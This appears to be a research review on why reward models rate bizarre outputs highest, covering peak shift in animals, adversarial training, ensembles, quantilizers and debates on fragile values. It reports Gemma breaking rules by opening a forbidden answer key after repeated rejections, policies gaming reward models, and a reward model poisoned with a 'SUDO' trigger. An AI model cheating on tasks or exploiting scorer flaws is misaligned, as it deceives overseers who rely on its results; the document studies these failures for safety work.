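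Jhaveri and colleagues accept that developers can alter the measures but argue that welfare-like states are still worth studying if they help to predict behaviour. On their definition, functional welfare consists of the welfare-like dispositions that vary with how well a model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. They find the approach of Ren and colleagues too broad, because knowing which conversations a model prefers reveals little about whether it will cheat on a task. They propose three tests:

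1. Several independent measures should move together.
2. The supposed state should predict behaviour in situations unlike the one that produced it.
3. If training has changed the state, the trained model should still differ from the original when both continue exactly the same conversation. Otherwise the training may have changed only how the model writes, and the model's calmer text may then have affected its later answers.

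After researchers rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers to ordinary requests four times, a judge model rated Gemma's frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection.

Gemma only partly passed the first test. Every measure moved towards distress, but each rose most in a different situation. Frustration, as rated by a judge, rose most when the researchers rejected answers to ordinary requests. Self-reported negative feeling rose most with a dismissive user who kept changing the requirements, and an internal measure of desperation rose most with a user in crisis. After the subject changed, Gemma still reported negative feelings, but the judge no longer detected frustration.

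The second test also gave a mixed result. Gemma broke rules in 65% of trials after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. Almost all of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted misbehaviour, with each standard deviation increase associated with about 31% higher odds, while the judge's ratings of the model's writing did not. But rejection didn't make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic, and pushing its internal state towards desperation didn't increase rule-breaking. Those pushes were small, so the lack of effect is only weak evidence that the state has no causal role.

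For the third test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, narrated in a neutral tone, and on examples of finding and fixing errors. When both versions continued the same conversations with seven rejections, the misbehaviour rate was 65% for the original and 48% for the fine-tuned version, so the training had changed more than the tone of the conversation. Most of the improvement also appeared after neutral replies, so it wasn't specific to rejection.

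The euphorics do fairly well on the first of these tests, because choices, ratings and sentiment all moved in the same direction. They do less well on the second, because the four-door experiment measures choices, which are close to what the search optimised, and the effect on unsafe requests was small. The third test doesn't apply, since the search didn't change the models' weights.

Williams proposes a version of the four-door experiment that would avoid the misread picture. In this "painkiller test", a model chooses among three buttons without knowing what they do. One pushes its internal state towards the supposed positive end, one towards the negative end, and one does nothing. The model would have to choose again before writing anything, or after a fixed dummy text, so that it couldn't infer its state from its own words. If the state works like pleasure, the model should return to the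 positive button, and more often when it starts from a negative state.

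## Do human judgements also diverge at the extreme?

People and other animals also respond most strongly to some things they would rarely or never meet in ordinary life. So the extent to which a model's unusual top-rated examples are evidence of a flaw depends partly on how unusual people's top-rated examples are.

The biologist Niko Tinbergen became known for experiments on such responses in animals. In one from 1942, which Ghirlanda and Enquist describe in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, male grayling butterflies saw dummies of females in different shades of grey. The darker the dummy, the more often the males flew after it. Biologists call an artificial stimulus *supernormal* if it gets a stronger response than the natural one. Ringed plovers, for example, lay light brown eggs with dark brown speckles but preferred white dummy eggs with black speckles. Exaggeration doesn't always strengthen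 the response. Gulls usually chose the lighter of two grey dummy eggs but didn't reliably prefer a white one to darker shades.

### Why learning by contrast shifts the peak

Animals can also learn a preference for an exaggerated stimulus. In 1959, the psychologist H. M. Hanson rewarded pigeons for responding to light with a wavelength of 550 nm but not to light of a slightly different wavelength. In later tests, the pigeons responded most to a wavelength on the opposite side of 550 nm from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*. The shift was larger when the two training wavelengths were closer together.

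Ghirlanda and Enquist explain it by the way stimuli overlap in the sense organs. Each light receptor responds best to one wavelength and less to its neighbours, so similar colours activate many of the same receptors. The overlap between two stimuli is the sum, over all receptors, of the activity from one multiplied by the activity from the other. The strength of an animal's response to a new stimulus s then depends on

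overlap(s, rewarded stimulus) − overlap(s, unrewarded stimulus)

The table shows this calculation for a rewarded colour of 550 nm and an unrewarded one of 560 nm. The calculation assumes that overlap falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 nm, a figure chosen for illustration.

| Test colour | Overlap with rewarded colour | Overlap with unrewarded colour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
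| 570 nm | 0.41 | 0.80 | −0.39 |
| 560 nm | 0.80 | 1.00 | −0.20 |
| 550 nm | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 540 nm | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 520 nm | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Moving from 550 to 540 nm only slightly reduces overlap with the rewarded colour, because a bell curve is nearly flat around its peak. It reduces overlap with the unrewarded colour much more, because the curve is steep on its sides. The difference between the two overlaps is greatest at about 540 nm. If the unrewarded colour were 590 nm instead, the difference would peak at about 549 nm, so there would be almost no shift.

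The same calculation predicts that the least attractive colour lies beyond the unrewarded one, as in the first row. Pigeons normally respond so little to colours in that range that the effect is hard to see. In 1965, Norman Guttman avoided this problem by first rewarding six pigeons for responding to 19 different colours. After training with 550 and 560 nm, their weakest responses were shifted away from the rewarded colour, as predicted.

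The peak does not shift when there is no similar stimulus to avoid. Pigeons that had learned to respond to a 1,000 Hz tone but not to silence responded most to tones near 1,000 Hz. *When time matters* explains that the shift should also disappear if there is an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one, because the two effects cancel out. Reward models learn from pairs of answers that are often similar, so their training is more like Hanson's than like training with a tone and silence.

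In Hanson's experiment, though, the pigeons' favourite colour was still close to the rewarded one. A very different colour activates few of the same receptors, so the response fades. With brightness and loudness, a stronger stimulus makes the same receptors more active instead of activating different ones. Suppose a single receptor has an activity of 0.6 for the rewarded light and 0.4 for the unrewarded one. For a light that gives it an activity of s, the difference is 0.6s − 0.4s = 0.2s, which keeps rising until the receptor reaches its limit. If the dimmer light is rewarded instead, the response rises as the light gets dimmer.

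Rats trained with noises of 78 and 87 decibels, one of them rewarded, responded more as the noise moved from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one, and more still beyond it. This happened whether the rewarded noise was the louder or the quieter. Their responses followed the same straight line as the log-odds of the ideal classifier for two bell curves.

*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed evidence from insects, fish, birds and mammals, including humans, and found this pattern in both learned and inherited responses. When a change only rearranged the stimulation, as with colour, the strongest response was not much above the response to familiar stimuli. When a change altered the intensity, some new stimuli got a considerably stronger response. The review found no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. A plover, for instance,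 might prefer a high-contrast egg because it has to tell eggs from the sand around them, although nobody had tested enough kinds of dummy egg to confirm this.

### The clearest case and the most typical one

Peak shift is harder to find in people, because they tend to look for a rule. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) asked students to sort pictures by which of two invented artists had made them. Each picture contained nine circles. One artist's circles were slightly bluer and the other's slightly greener, and the two artists' circles also differed in size. After 120 practice pictures with feedback, the students sorted new ones, some with much more extreme colours or sizes. They also rated how typical each picture was of the artist they had chosen.

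The 95 students who could use the same rule throughout the test sorted pictures more accurately towards the extremes, but rated those pictures as less typical. This makes sense, since "the bluer ones are Evan's" is easiest to apply to a very blue picture, even if Evan has never painted anything like it. The instructions had pointed out that the two judgements could differ, which may have encouraged the students to separate them.

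For another 89 students, the rule helped little with half of the test pictures. Their accuracy seemed to peak just beyond the practice pictures and then dip, as a pigeon's responses would, but the evidence for the dip was weak. The dip was clearer right after a picture on which the rule hadn't helped, though Lee and Livesey decided to check this only after seeing the results. People may therefore use both a rule and resemblance to familiar cases, and rely more on resemblance when the rule doesn't help.

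A reward model returns one number, which can't capture the distinction these students made. The number can rank one text above another, but it can't separately show that the higher-ranked text is unlike any answer in the model's training data.

People sometimes want something even when they can tell it is extreme. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives chocolate as an example of a supernormal stimulus for humans. Sugar and fat both taste rewarding, and manufacturers have adjusted their recipes for the greatest effect, which is a search for a maximal example scored by human taste. Caricature may be another case. Scientific American's *Extreme Function* attributes the appeal of an exaggerated drawing of Richard Nixon to peak shift. These comparisons are looser than the animal experiments, but people can still recognise chocolate as food and the drawing as Nixon.

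### When the best example should be unusual

For some concepts, the best example ought to be atypical. In 1985, the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished two things that can make something a good member of a category. One is resemblance to the other members, as when a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. The other is closeness to an *ideal*, a property that serves the category's purpose. For "foods to eat on a diet", the ideal is zero calories, although hardly any food that dieters eat reaches it. A food with an average number of calories for the category would be more typical but a worse example.

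Barsalou and later researchers found that ideals matter in ordinary categories of natural and manufactured things, and in social and consumer categories, as well as in categories that people put together for a purpose. Human rankings of the "greatest thing" fit this finding, since visitors to EloEverything ranked "Universe" first, and the universe is not a typical thing.

"Good answer" is a category with a purpose, so the unusual features of a reward model's top-rated response should be judged by whether they serve that purpose. Ideals also apply only to members of the category. A pebble has no calories, but nobody would call it the best diet food, because it isn't food. Similarly, the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers can't be the best answer, because it isn't an answer.

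### Moral theories and their best worlds

With values, it's much less clear which extremes to rule out. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) starts with happiness. Everyone would agree that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, but different measures of happiness put different countries first. Scandinavian countries come first when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries come first for positive emotion, and African countries for how meaningful people find their lives.

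Alexander suggests that children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, which don't settle whether it means having positive emotions or being satisfied with life. Two people can therefore learn slightly different concepts and agree almost all the time. They discover the difference only when someone asks whether Finns, who rate their lives highly, are happier than Costa Ricans, who report more positive emotion.

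The essay *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"* objects that meaning and positive emotion conflict in ordinary lives too, because the most meaningful lives involve a constant struggle against adversity. If so, people's concepts of happiness may already differ noticeably in everyday cases. The surveys don't show whether this is true, since countries with high averages on one measure could still contain many people who are high on both.

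Alexander mainly discusses morality. Under most moral theories, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad, and people find a theory plausible largely because it implies these judgements. But someone with unlimited power would create very different worlds depending on which theory they followed. Alexander's deliberately absurd examples include a utilitarian universe filled with rats on heroin and a religious one where everybody sings praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

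In the statistical account of diverging tails, the winner on one measure still does fairly well on the other. The person with the strongest arms, for example, usually has a good grip too. Alexander doubts that this applies to moral theories, because from a religious point of view a universe of drugged rats is an abomination rather than a second-best outcome. He compares the theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track for many stations and then end on opposite sides of the map.

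This divergence can also happen within one person. Someone whose sense of right and wrong developed in situations where moral theories mostly agree may have learned to follow all of them at once. Every world that takes one theory to its limit then seems repugnant to them because it violates the others. Alexander concludes that it may be impossible to find a morality fit for a future that extreme, even for someone who knows exactly which moral rules people now use. This is a problem for those who think, as Alexander does, that morality depends on human ideas of it. If there are moral facts independent of those ideas, the right course is whatever the facts require.

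### Rejecting an extreme on reflection

The strongest reply is that people can think about an extreme case, find something wrong with it and change their minds, rather than accept whatever their intuitions or principles first favour. For example, someone might believe that only happiness matters until they consider the philosopher Robert Nozick's imagined machine, which could give its user any experiences they wanted. Many people who consider it decide that they also care about what really happens outside their own minds. Philosophers, following John Rawls, call this process of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*.

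One commenter on Alexander's essay argued that people's disgust at both extremes suggests they do have a moral standard for extreme cases, and that neither theory describes it. Someone with no such standard should find either extreme acceptable.

Another commenter, gjm, answered that disgust may be only a first reaction. A person might be more upset by the killing of cute animals than of ugly ones, then decide on reflection that cuteness is irrelevant. Strong feelings about an extreme world could be equally unreliable, and reflection might not settle the question. Several copies of the same person, given the same arguments, might reach different conclusions because of something as trivial as their mood.

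This second point limits what reflection can do, but it doesn't refute the reply. The first commenter then condemned both the painless extermination of all sentient beings and a universe filled with beings whose lives are meaningless. A person can reject both without knowing which is worse or what the best possible world would be. Reflection is probably more reliable for ruling out extremes than for choosing among the remaining worlds.

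Unlike a reward model, a person who first gave a strange answer a high rating could still notice the problem and withdraw the rating.

### How far the comparison excuses the models

If a model's highest-rated example is unlike ordinary cases, that doesn't by itself show that the model has learned an alien concept, because pigeons, dieters and moral philosophers also favour examples unlike ordinary ones. In extreme moral cases, people may have no settled judgement to compare with the model's, which would make any gap between the two hard to define and measure.

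The comparison is also unfair to the models because they can be tested more thoroughly. Researchers can try as many strings as they like on a fixed copy of a reward model, whereas Tinbergen had a limited set of dummies, and a human judge gets tired, remembers earlier examples and becomes suspicious. The Skywork gibberish came from a search for that model's weak points, which a person may not share, much as the euphoric images had little or no effect on other models. An equally thorough search on a human judge might find examples that produce equally bad judgements.

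But people can usually recognise gibberish without practice or long reflection. The known human weaknesses mostly involve exaggerated versions of things people have reason to want, such as sweetness and fat. Developers use a reward model as a substitute for human judges. If it scores a jumble of code fragments above a story that those judges would choose at a glance, it has failed as a substitute, even if the judges have weaknesses of their own.

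## Can the gap be narrowed?

Developers can try to correct the scorer, so that people would agree with its highest ratings, or they can search less hard, so that they rarely reach the inputs on which the scorer is most wrong. Correcting the scorer takes extra data and computing power, and it tends to fix only the kinds of error someone has already found. Searching less hard helps even if nobody knows where the errors are, but it also misses good answers that are hard to find.

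### Adversarial training in computer vision

The clearest success so far is with images. Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on a set of photographs. Adversarial training instead minimises

the average, over photographs x, of the largest loss at x + δ for any small change δ

At each training step, a search finds the small change to a photograph that most misleads the classifier. The classifier then learns to label the altered photograph correctly, so it can no longer rely on faint patterns that such a change would erase.

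In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) searched for images that robust classifiers would score highly. The searches produced varied, recognisable animals and objects, whereas similar searches on ordinary classifiers had produced static and repeating patterns. The researchers added no rule about what photographs look like and only limited how far each image could move from its starting point, a random image with roughly the colours and layout of the chosen class.

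The starting point probably supplied some of the realism, but it can't explain all of it. Most pictures had to stay within 40 units of the starting point. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, two images of this size can be at most 388 units apart. In another test, the researchers started from photographs of one class, searched for a different class, and allowed a distance of 300. The results still resembled the target class.

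The ImageNet classifier behind these pictures was right only 45% of the time, far less often than an ordinary network of the same design. A scorer can therefore be worse on typical examples and still have much better maximal ones, the reverse of the Skywork reward model. But adversarial training doesn't remove every wrong cue. One classifier associated horses with blue sky, so the search could not turn zebras into plausible horses.

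### Adversarial training for text

Text can't be changed gradually as an image can, so a developer has to find whole answers that the reward model overrates. To avoid asking a person about each answer, the developer also needs some other sign that it is bad.

Bukharin and colleagues used disagreement between two reward models as that sign. They trained a language model, the attacker, to maximise

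R₁(answer) − λ × R₂(answer)

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from a second one. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so the attacker mainly looked for answers that the second model disliked. An answer earned this reward only if R₁ also rated it above the average ordinary answer.

Disagreement is a useful sign only when it is large. In the simulated setting, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 with the quality of the attacker's answers.

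The attacks also worked on three leading reward models, and each had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. In 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, human judges agreed that the reward model had ranked the pair wrongly.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs of answers to its training data. In each pair, an ordinary answer was marked as better and an attacker's answer as worse. They then retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

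A policy trained on the repaired model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as one trained on an ordinary reward model. Its best answers were only slightly better, so the main gain was that training could run longer before the answers got worse. Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%, so performance on typical examples did not drop, unlike with images. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. Other language models and a reward model judged the policies in the realistic setting, so they may have missed faults that people would notice.

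The repair also has a built-in bias towards typical answers. Nobody checks the new pairs, so if the second reward model wrongly gives a low score to an excellent but unusual answer, training will mark that answer as worse. And if both models overrate an answer, the attacker isn't designed to find it.

It is unclear whether this approach would protect a reward model from gibberish that outscores GPT-5's answers, because Bukharin and colleagues' attacker started from ordinary language and mostly kept to it. Zhang and colleagues suggest future work on adversarial training with their own gibberish. Marking those strings as bad would probably be easy, but the paper's two searches found strings with very different scores, so removing one kind might leave others. Bukharin and colleagues also found that using many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse, probably because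 the pairs were too similar.

### Averaging several reward models

An older idea is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with groups of five reward models, called ensembles. They trained five base language models from scratch, with different random starting values and samples of text, and made five reward models from each. Some ensembles combined the five reward models from one base model, and others combined one from each base model.

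All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. But when two with different base models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Averaging should help when models disagree like this, and it did. In a test on summaries, the answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with a shared base model and 90% for ensembles with different ones.

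The judge in that test was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons. When a separate language model judged the policies, it found more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The first judge had probably learned some of the same errors as the models it was judging.

Shared errors limit how much averaging several scorers can help. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, value and error contributed equally to the scores, and the winner had a value of about 2.3. Averaging five scorers with independent errors would raise this to about 3.0. If the scorers share half of their error variance, averaging five would raise it only to 2.56, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it only to 2.65.

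Far from the training data, the models in an ensemble can share nearly all of their error. Five copies of the earlier straight line, each fitted to answers with little detail, would all rate the same terrible answer highest. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement wouldn't help, because their ratings would agree.

Eisenstein and colleagues saw this happen with real reward models. In one set of comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, the policy wrote lists about half the time. Summaries doubled in length when the training comparisons were about quality. When the goal was factual accuracy, they became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary makes fewer claims that could be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits.

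Training five large base models is also expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later methods that save money by giving one network several output layers, training small add-ons to a shared model, or averaging the weights of several models into one. These reward models usually start from the same base model, so they are likely to share any preferences inherited from it.

### Repairing a reward model from the inside

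A developer can also look for signs of error in the reward model's internal state. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied cases in which a small change to two answers reversed a reward model's choice between them. Some changes were paraphrases, and others added a phrase to each answer. One model correctly preferred August 2, 1776 to July 4 as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched when the correct answer ended with a warning that it might be harmful or misleading and the wrong one ended with an assurance that it was helpful and safe.

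Like Riggs, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a reward model's internal state into features. On comparisons about harmlessness, a simple classifier using features from the Llama-based Skywork model detected preference-reversing paraphrases 94.6% of the time. Using the raw internal state instead, it was right only 50.9% of the time, about as often as guessing.

They then tried two repairs that left the reward model's weights unchanged. The first, feature steering, suppresses the features that the altered answers activate unusually strongly. The second, residual correction, learns a small adjustment to the score from all the features. The table shows the results for the Skywork model on pairs whose ranking the changes had reversed, so without a repair the model would get none of them right.

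| Repair | Kind of change | Reversed pairs now correct | Unaltered pairs still correct | Change on RewardBench 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | Paraphrase | 29.5% | 85.8% | −5.6 |
| Feature steering | Added phrase | 25.2% | 83.9% | −5.7 |
| Residual correction | Paraphrase | 20.5% | 93.8% | +0.1 |
| Residual correction | Added phrase | 81.3% | 96.1% | −0.6 |

Residual correction works well against added phrases, with little downside, but fails against most paraphrases. Steering did better on another model, whose training data had been deliberately corrupted so that the word "SUDO" in a request reversed its preferences. On the same harmlessness comparisons, steering corrected 95.1% of the affected pairs and residual correction 21.3%.

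Some of the reversals may be reasonable, since even a false warning that an answer may be misleading is information about the answer. The more serious limitation is that the repairs are trained on examples of the changes they are meant to resist, so a search for high scores could still find other errors, including errors in the corrected score. The study suggests monitoring the unstable features while a policy trains, but does not test this.

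### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can lower the score of any answer that looks unfamiliar, rather than finding particular errors. This is a form of *pessimism*, the principle of assuming the worst about options whose value is uncertain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies it to best-of-N sampling.

They trained a small network, the predictor, to reproduce part of a reward model's internal state on ordinary answers. The predictor should do this well on answers like those it was trained on and badly on others, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The researchers call the method caution, because some learning systems use the same kind of error as a reward for exploring. The adjusted score is

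r(answer) − λ × (the predictor's squared error on the answer)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero, this is ordinary best-of-N.

Larger predictors reproduced the internal state more accurately but gave worse results, because they also did well on unfamiliar answers. The penalty was also much less useful when the predictor learned to copy a network with random weights instead of the internal state.

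Yu and colleagues sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BigBench-Hard). Each cell in the table shows the best accuracy at any number of answers, then the accuracy at 512 answers.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
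|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best. A typical answer is safer than a high-scoring one when the reward model can't recognise correct work.

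Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the researchers' examples, the answer that the reward model rated highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format. Caution moved it down to 996th place and moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th to first. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer a few choices, so an accuracy of 1.7% is well below guessing. This suggests that many of the selected answers did not give their result in a form that the test accepted. Caution would be less impressive if it mainly detected missing answer lines, because a simple rule could do the same.

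Every question in these tests also had a correct answer that an ordinary-looking solution could reach. Familiarity is a worse guide when people want something surprising. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes an attempt to reward a chatbot for humour. Shuffled nonsense passed a check for surprise, so the researchers added a fluency score, which caught it. But the combined reward also rejected some witty replies and failed further validation, so they didn't use it for training.

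### Choosing at random from the best few per cent

The KL penalty and early stopping both weaken the search, but neither guarantees much about rare, disastrous answers. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed *quantilizers*, which give a stronger guarantee about such answers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises this work, which appeared at a conference in 2016.

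A quantilizer needs a base distribution of ordinary options, such as the answers a language model gives before any optimisation. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, a developer could draw 1,000 answers, keep the ten highest-scoring ones, and use one of those at random.

Let γ(a) be the base probability of answer a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer gives it. Answers below the cut-off have a Q of zero. The rest keep their relative probabilities, but these now have to add up to 1 instead of q, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. Therefore, for every answer,

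Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now suppose each answer has some hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the score may miss completely. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The last sum is the expected cost of using the base distribution directly. A quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times as high when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times as high when q = 0.01. If one in a million base answers is disastrous, at most one in 10,000 answers from the quantilizer with q = 0.01 will be. This bound holds even if the scorer gives every disastrous answer its highest score.

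Quantilizing closes the loophole that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. In the earlier example, a policy could make answers with enormous errors ten million times as common while keeping its KL divergence below 0.1. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as common.

Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, because an answer's chance of winning among N draws is at most N times its base probability. But a quantilizer gets higher-ranked answers for the same limit on risk. If no scores tie, the winner of best-of-100 is on average about 1% of the way down the base ranking, while the answer from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is on average 0.5% of the way down. According to MIRI, no method with the same limit on risk can do better than a quantilizer.

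### What a quantilizer gives up

The limit applies to good answers as well as bad ones. If the base model writes a brilliant answer once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000.

In the earlier example, a straight line was fitted to answers with little detail (x between 0 and 2). Suppose base answers are spread evenly over that range, which gives them an average quality of 0.93. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks answers with x between 1.8 and 2, whose average quality is 1.72, compared with −40 for the answer found by an unrestricted search. But the best possible answer, at x = 10, has a quality of 5, and no value of q makes the quantilizer pick it because the base distribution never produces it.

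The guarantee also depends on the quality of the base distribution. If that distribution already contains a bad habit, such as unnecessary mentions of goblins, the habit counts as ordinary. MIRI notes another problem when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. The base distribution may be acceptable only because its benefits offset its harms, and a quantilizer can multiply the harms without keeping the benefits.

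Repeated choices also weaken the guarantee. Two independent choices with q = 0.01 can make a particular pair of answers 10,000 times as likely. If each answer does harm separately, the total harm is still at most 100 times the base total. But that limit can fail if the harm depends on the combination, as when several harmless-looking answers together explain how to make a weapon. Applying the method to single tokens would weaken the guarantee further, since even with q = 0.5, a particular string of ten tokens could become 1,024 times as likely.

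Ryan Carey's 2019 post *When to use quantilization* examines which assumptions the method needs. In Taylor's original setting, whatever the score leaves out can only make an option worse. Under that assumption, a quantilizer gives the highest guaranteed minimum true value. The assumption suits a developer who is mainly worried about harms the score misses, but it is less suitable when the score leaves out things that make an option better.

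An online reference page, *Quantilization*, calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. That seems fair for a system that acts in the world, since nobody has a precise distribution of the actions a sensible person might take. It is less true of a chatbot, because the language model itself is the base distribution, and drawing 1,000 answers from it is simple, though it takes a lot of compute.

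How typical a model's answers should be depends on the task. A customer who wants help with a refund loses little if the chatbot never gives an answer that its base model would write less than once in 10,000 attempts. Someone who wants a new mathematical proof may need an answer that rare, and it is safe to search hard for one because a proof checker can verify it. The choice is harder for tasks such as comedy, where the best answers are unusual and only a learned scorer is available to recognise them.

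## Does the gap show that a model has learned the wrong values?

The gap alone does not show that a model has learned the wrong values. A scorer can capture a concept well enough for ordinary use and still give its highest rating to a bizarre example. Such an example does show that the scorer is a poor target for an unrestricted search, so much of the dispute is about whether future AI systems will run such searches.

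### Typical faces and the most facelike image

In 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, published a list of counterarguments to the usual case that advanced AI threatens human survival. One of them answered the claim that human values are so intricate that a machine would leave out something essential. Grace pointed out that faces are intricate too, and that a picture without a nose no longer looks like a normal face. Yet image generators trained on photographs include the nose, and they get countless other details right that nobody listed for them. Perhaps machines can learn values in the same way.

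Nate Soares of MIRI answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". He seems to have meant the image that a face detector would score highest, which he didn't expect to resemble a person.

Several people in the discussion objected that nobody uses face generators that way. A generator turns random noise into a sample, and extra computing power makes the samples more realistic, not more extreme. One commenter tried the nearest thing to a "most facelike" request that a generator accepts, which is to set all the random inputs to zero, their most probable value. The result was an ordinary face. (This is different from finding the most probable image, which can be a blur, because a generator spreads some regions of its random inputs over many more images than others.)

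Soares's defenders replied that Grace's example was about the wrong kind of system. An agent pursuing a goal has to choose options by how good they are. Someone who wants to write an excellent essay needs a reliable way to tell which essay is best, not which is most typical. Producing typical members of a category and ranking extreme ones are separate abilities, and the second is much harder to get right. The Skywork reward models support this, since each started as a language model that could write fluent answers but came to rank gibberish above GPT-5's answers.

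But an agent could also plan by sampling. One commenter described a planner built like a diffusion model, which would generate realistic sequences of events and use a scorer to steer them towards a goal:

p(plan | goal) ∝ p(plan) × p(goal | plan)

This is Bayes' rule again, applied to plans instead of faces. The first factor keeps the plan realistic, and the second comes from the scorer. The same commenter noted that when researchers give the scorer more weight in such planners, the plans score higher but become less realistic.

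With a moderate weight, the danger is a realistic but terrible plan, rather than one that resembles gibberish. A weak scorer might fail to distinguish it from a good realistic plan, as if someone asked for a picture of a happy person and got a lifelike picture of a corpse. Looking at the scorer's maximal example wouldn't reveal this fault.

A planner that stays close to typical plans might struggle to find much better futures, a drawback that also limits quantilizers. A participant on Soares's side predicted that a generator trained on every kind of photograph except faces would struggle to produce a convincing face, however good the detector steering it. A much better future might be just as unfamiliar to a planner trained on the present. Typical plans also aren't necessarily safe. A planner that imitates human actions might build a powerful AI that maximises a score, because a human might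 well do that.

Santurkar and colleagues had already partly answered Soares's challenge in 2019, when they searched for images that adversarially trained classifiers would score highly and got recognisable animals and objects. Those searches were limited in how far they could go, but they show that learning from examples need not produce a strange maximal example. Nobody has come as close to answering the challenge for text.

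### How fragile is value?

Soares's reply belongs to an older line of argument. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, argued that human value is *fragile*, meaning that losing a single part of it could leave the future worthless. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses three of Yudkowsky's examples in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Without boredom, a civilisation might replay its best experience forever. If it didn't care about contact with reality, it might put everyone in experience machines. If it didn't care about consciousness, it might create a flourishing society in which nobody feels anything.

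Carlsmith knows of no better formal argument for this than extremal Goodhart. Let U be what people truly value and V a slightly wrong version of it. If U and V are no longer correlated among the options that a powerful optimiser can reach, the option with the highest V has the same expected U as one picked at random. A random option here would be a random arrangement of matter, which is worth nothing to most people.

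As Carlsmith points out, this isn't an airtight argument, because someone would still have to show when and why the correlation breaks down. One can measure the damage in a particular case by letting each function choose its favourite option and comparing the results by the true standard:

loss = U(the best option according to U) − U(the best option according to V)

Suppose a society divides ten units of effort among ten things people care about. In the first row of the table, all ten are essential, and U is the tenth root of the product of the ten amounts. In the second row, more of one can make up for less of another, and U is the average of the square roots of the amounts. In both cases, U is highest when each thing gets one unit, which gives a U of 1. The table shows what U is when the society maximises V instead.

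| How the ten things combine | V leaves one out | V gives one half its proper weight |
|---|---|---|
| All are essential | 0 | 0.98 |
| One can make up for another | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Only one of the four mistakes is a disaster. Leaving out an essential thing destroys all value, because the optimiser allocates nothing to it, while halving its weight loses only 2% of the value. This supports Grace's objection, reported by Carlsmith, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of "slightly different" values. Each removes a whole component. Yudkowsky does seem to think the point extends to many small changes. He wrote that if one mutates an exact description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result "falls off rapidly". The 2% result doesn't refute this, because V is wrong about only one weight in that case. A learned scorer can also be wildly wrong about options unlike its training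 data, and then the size of its error on familiar options doesn't indicate how large the loss will be.

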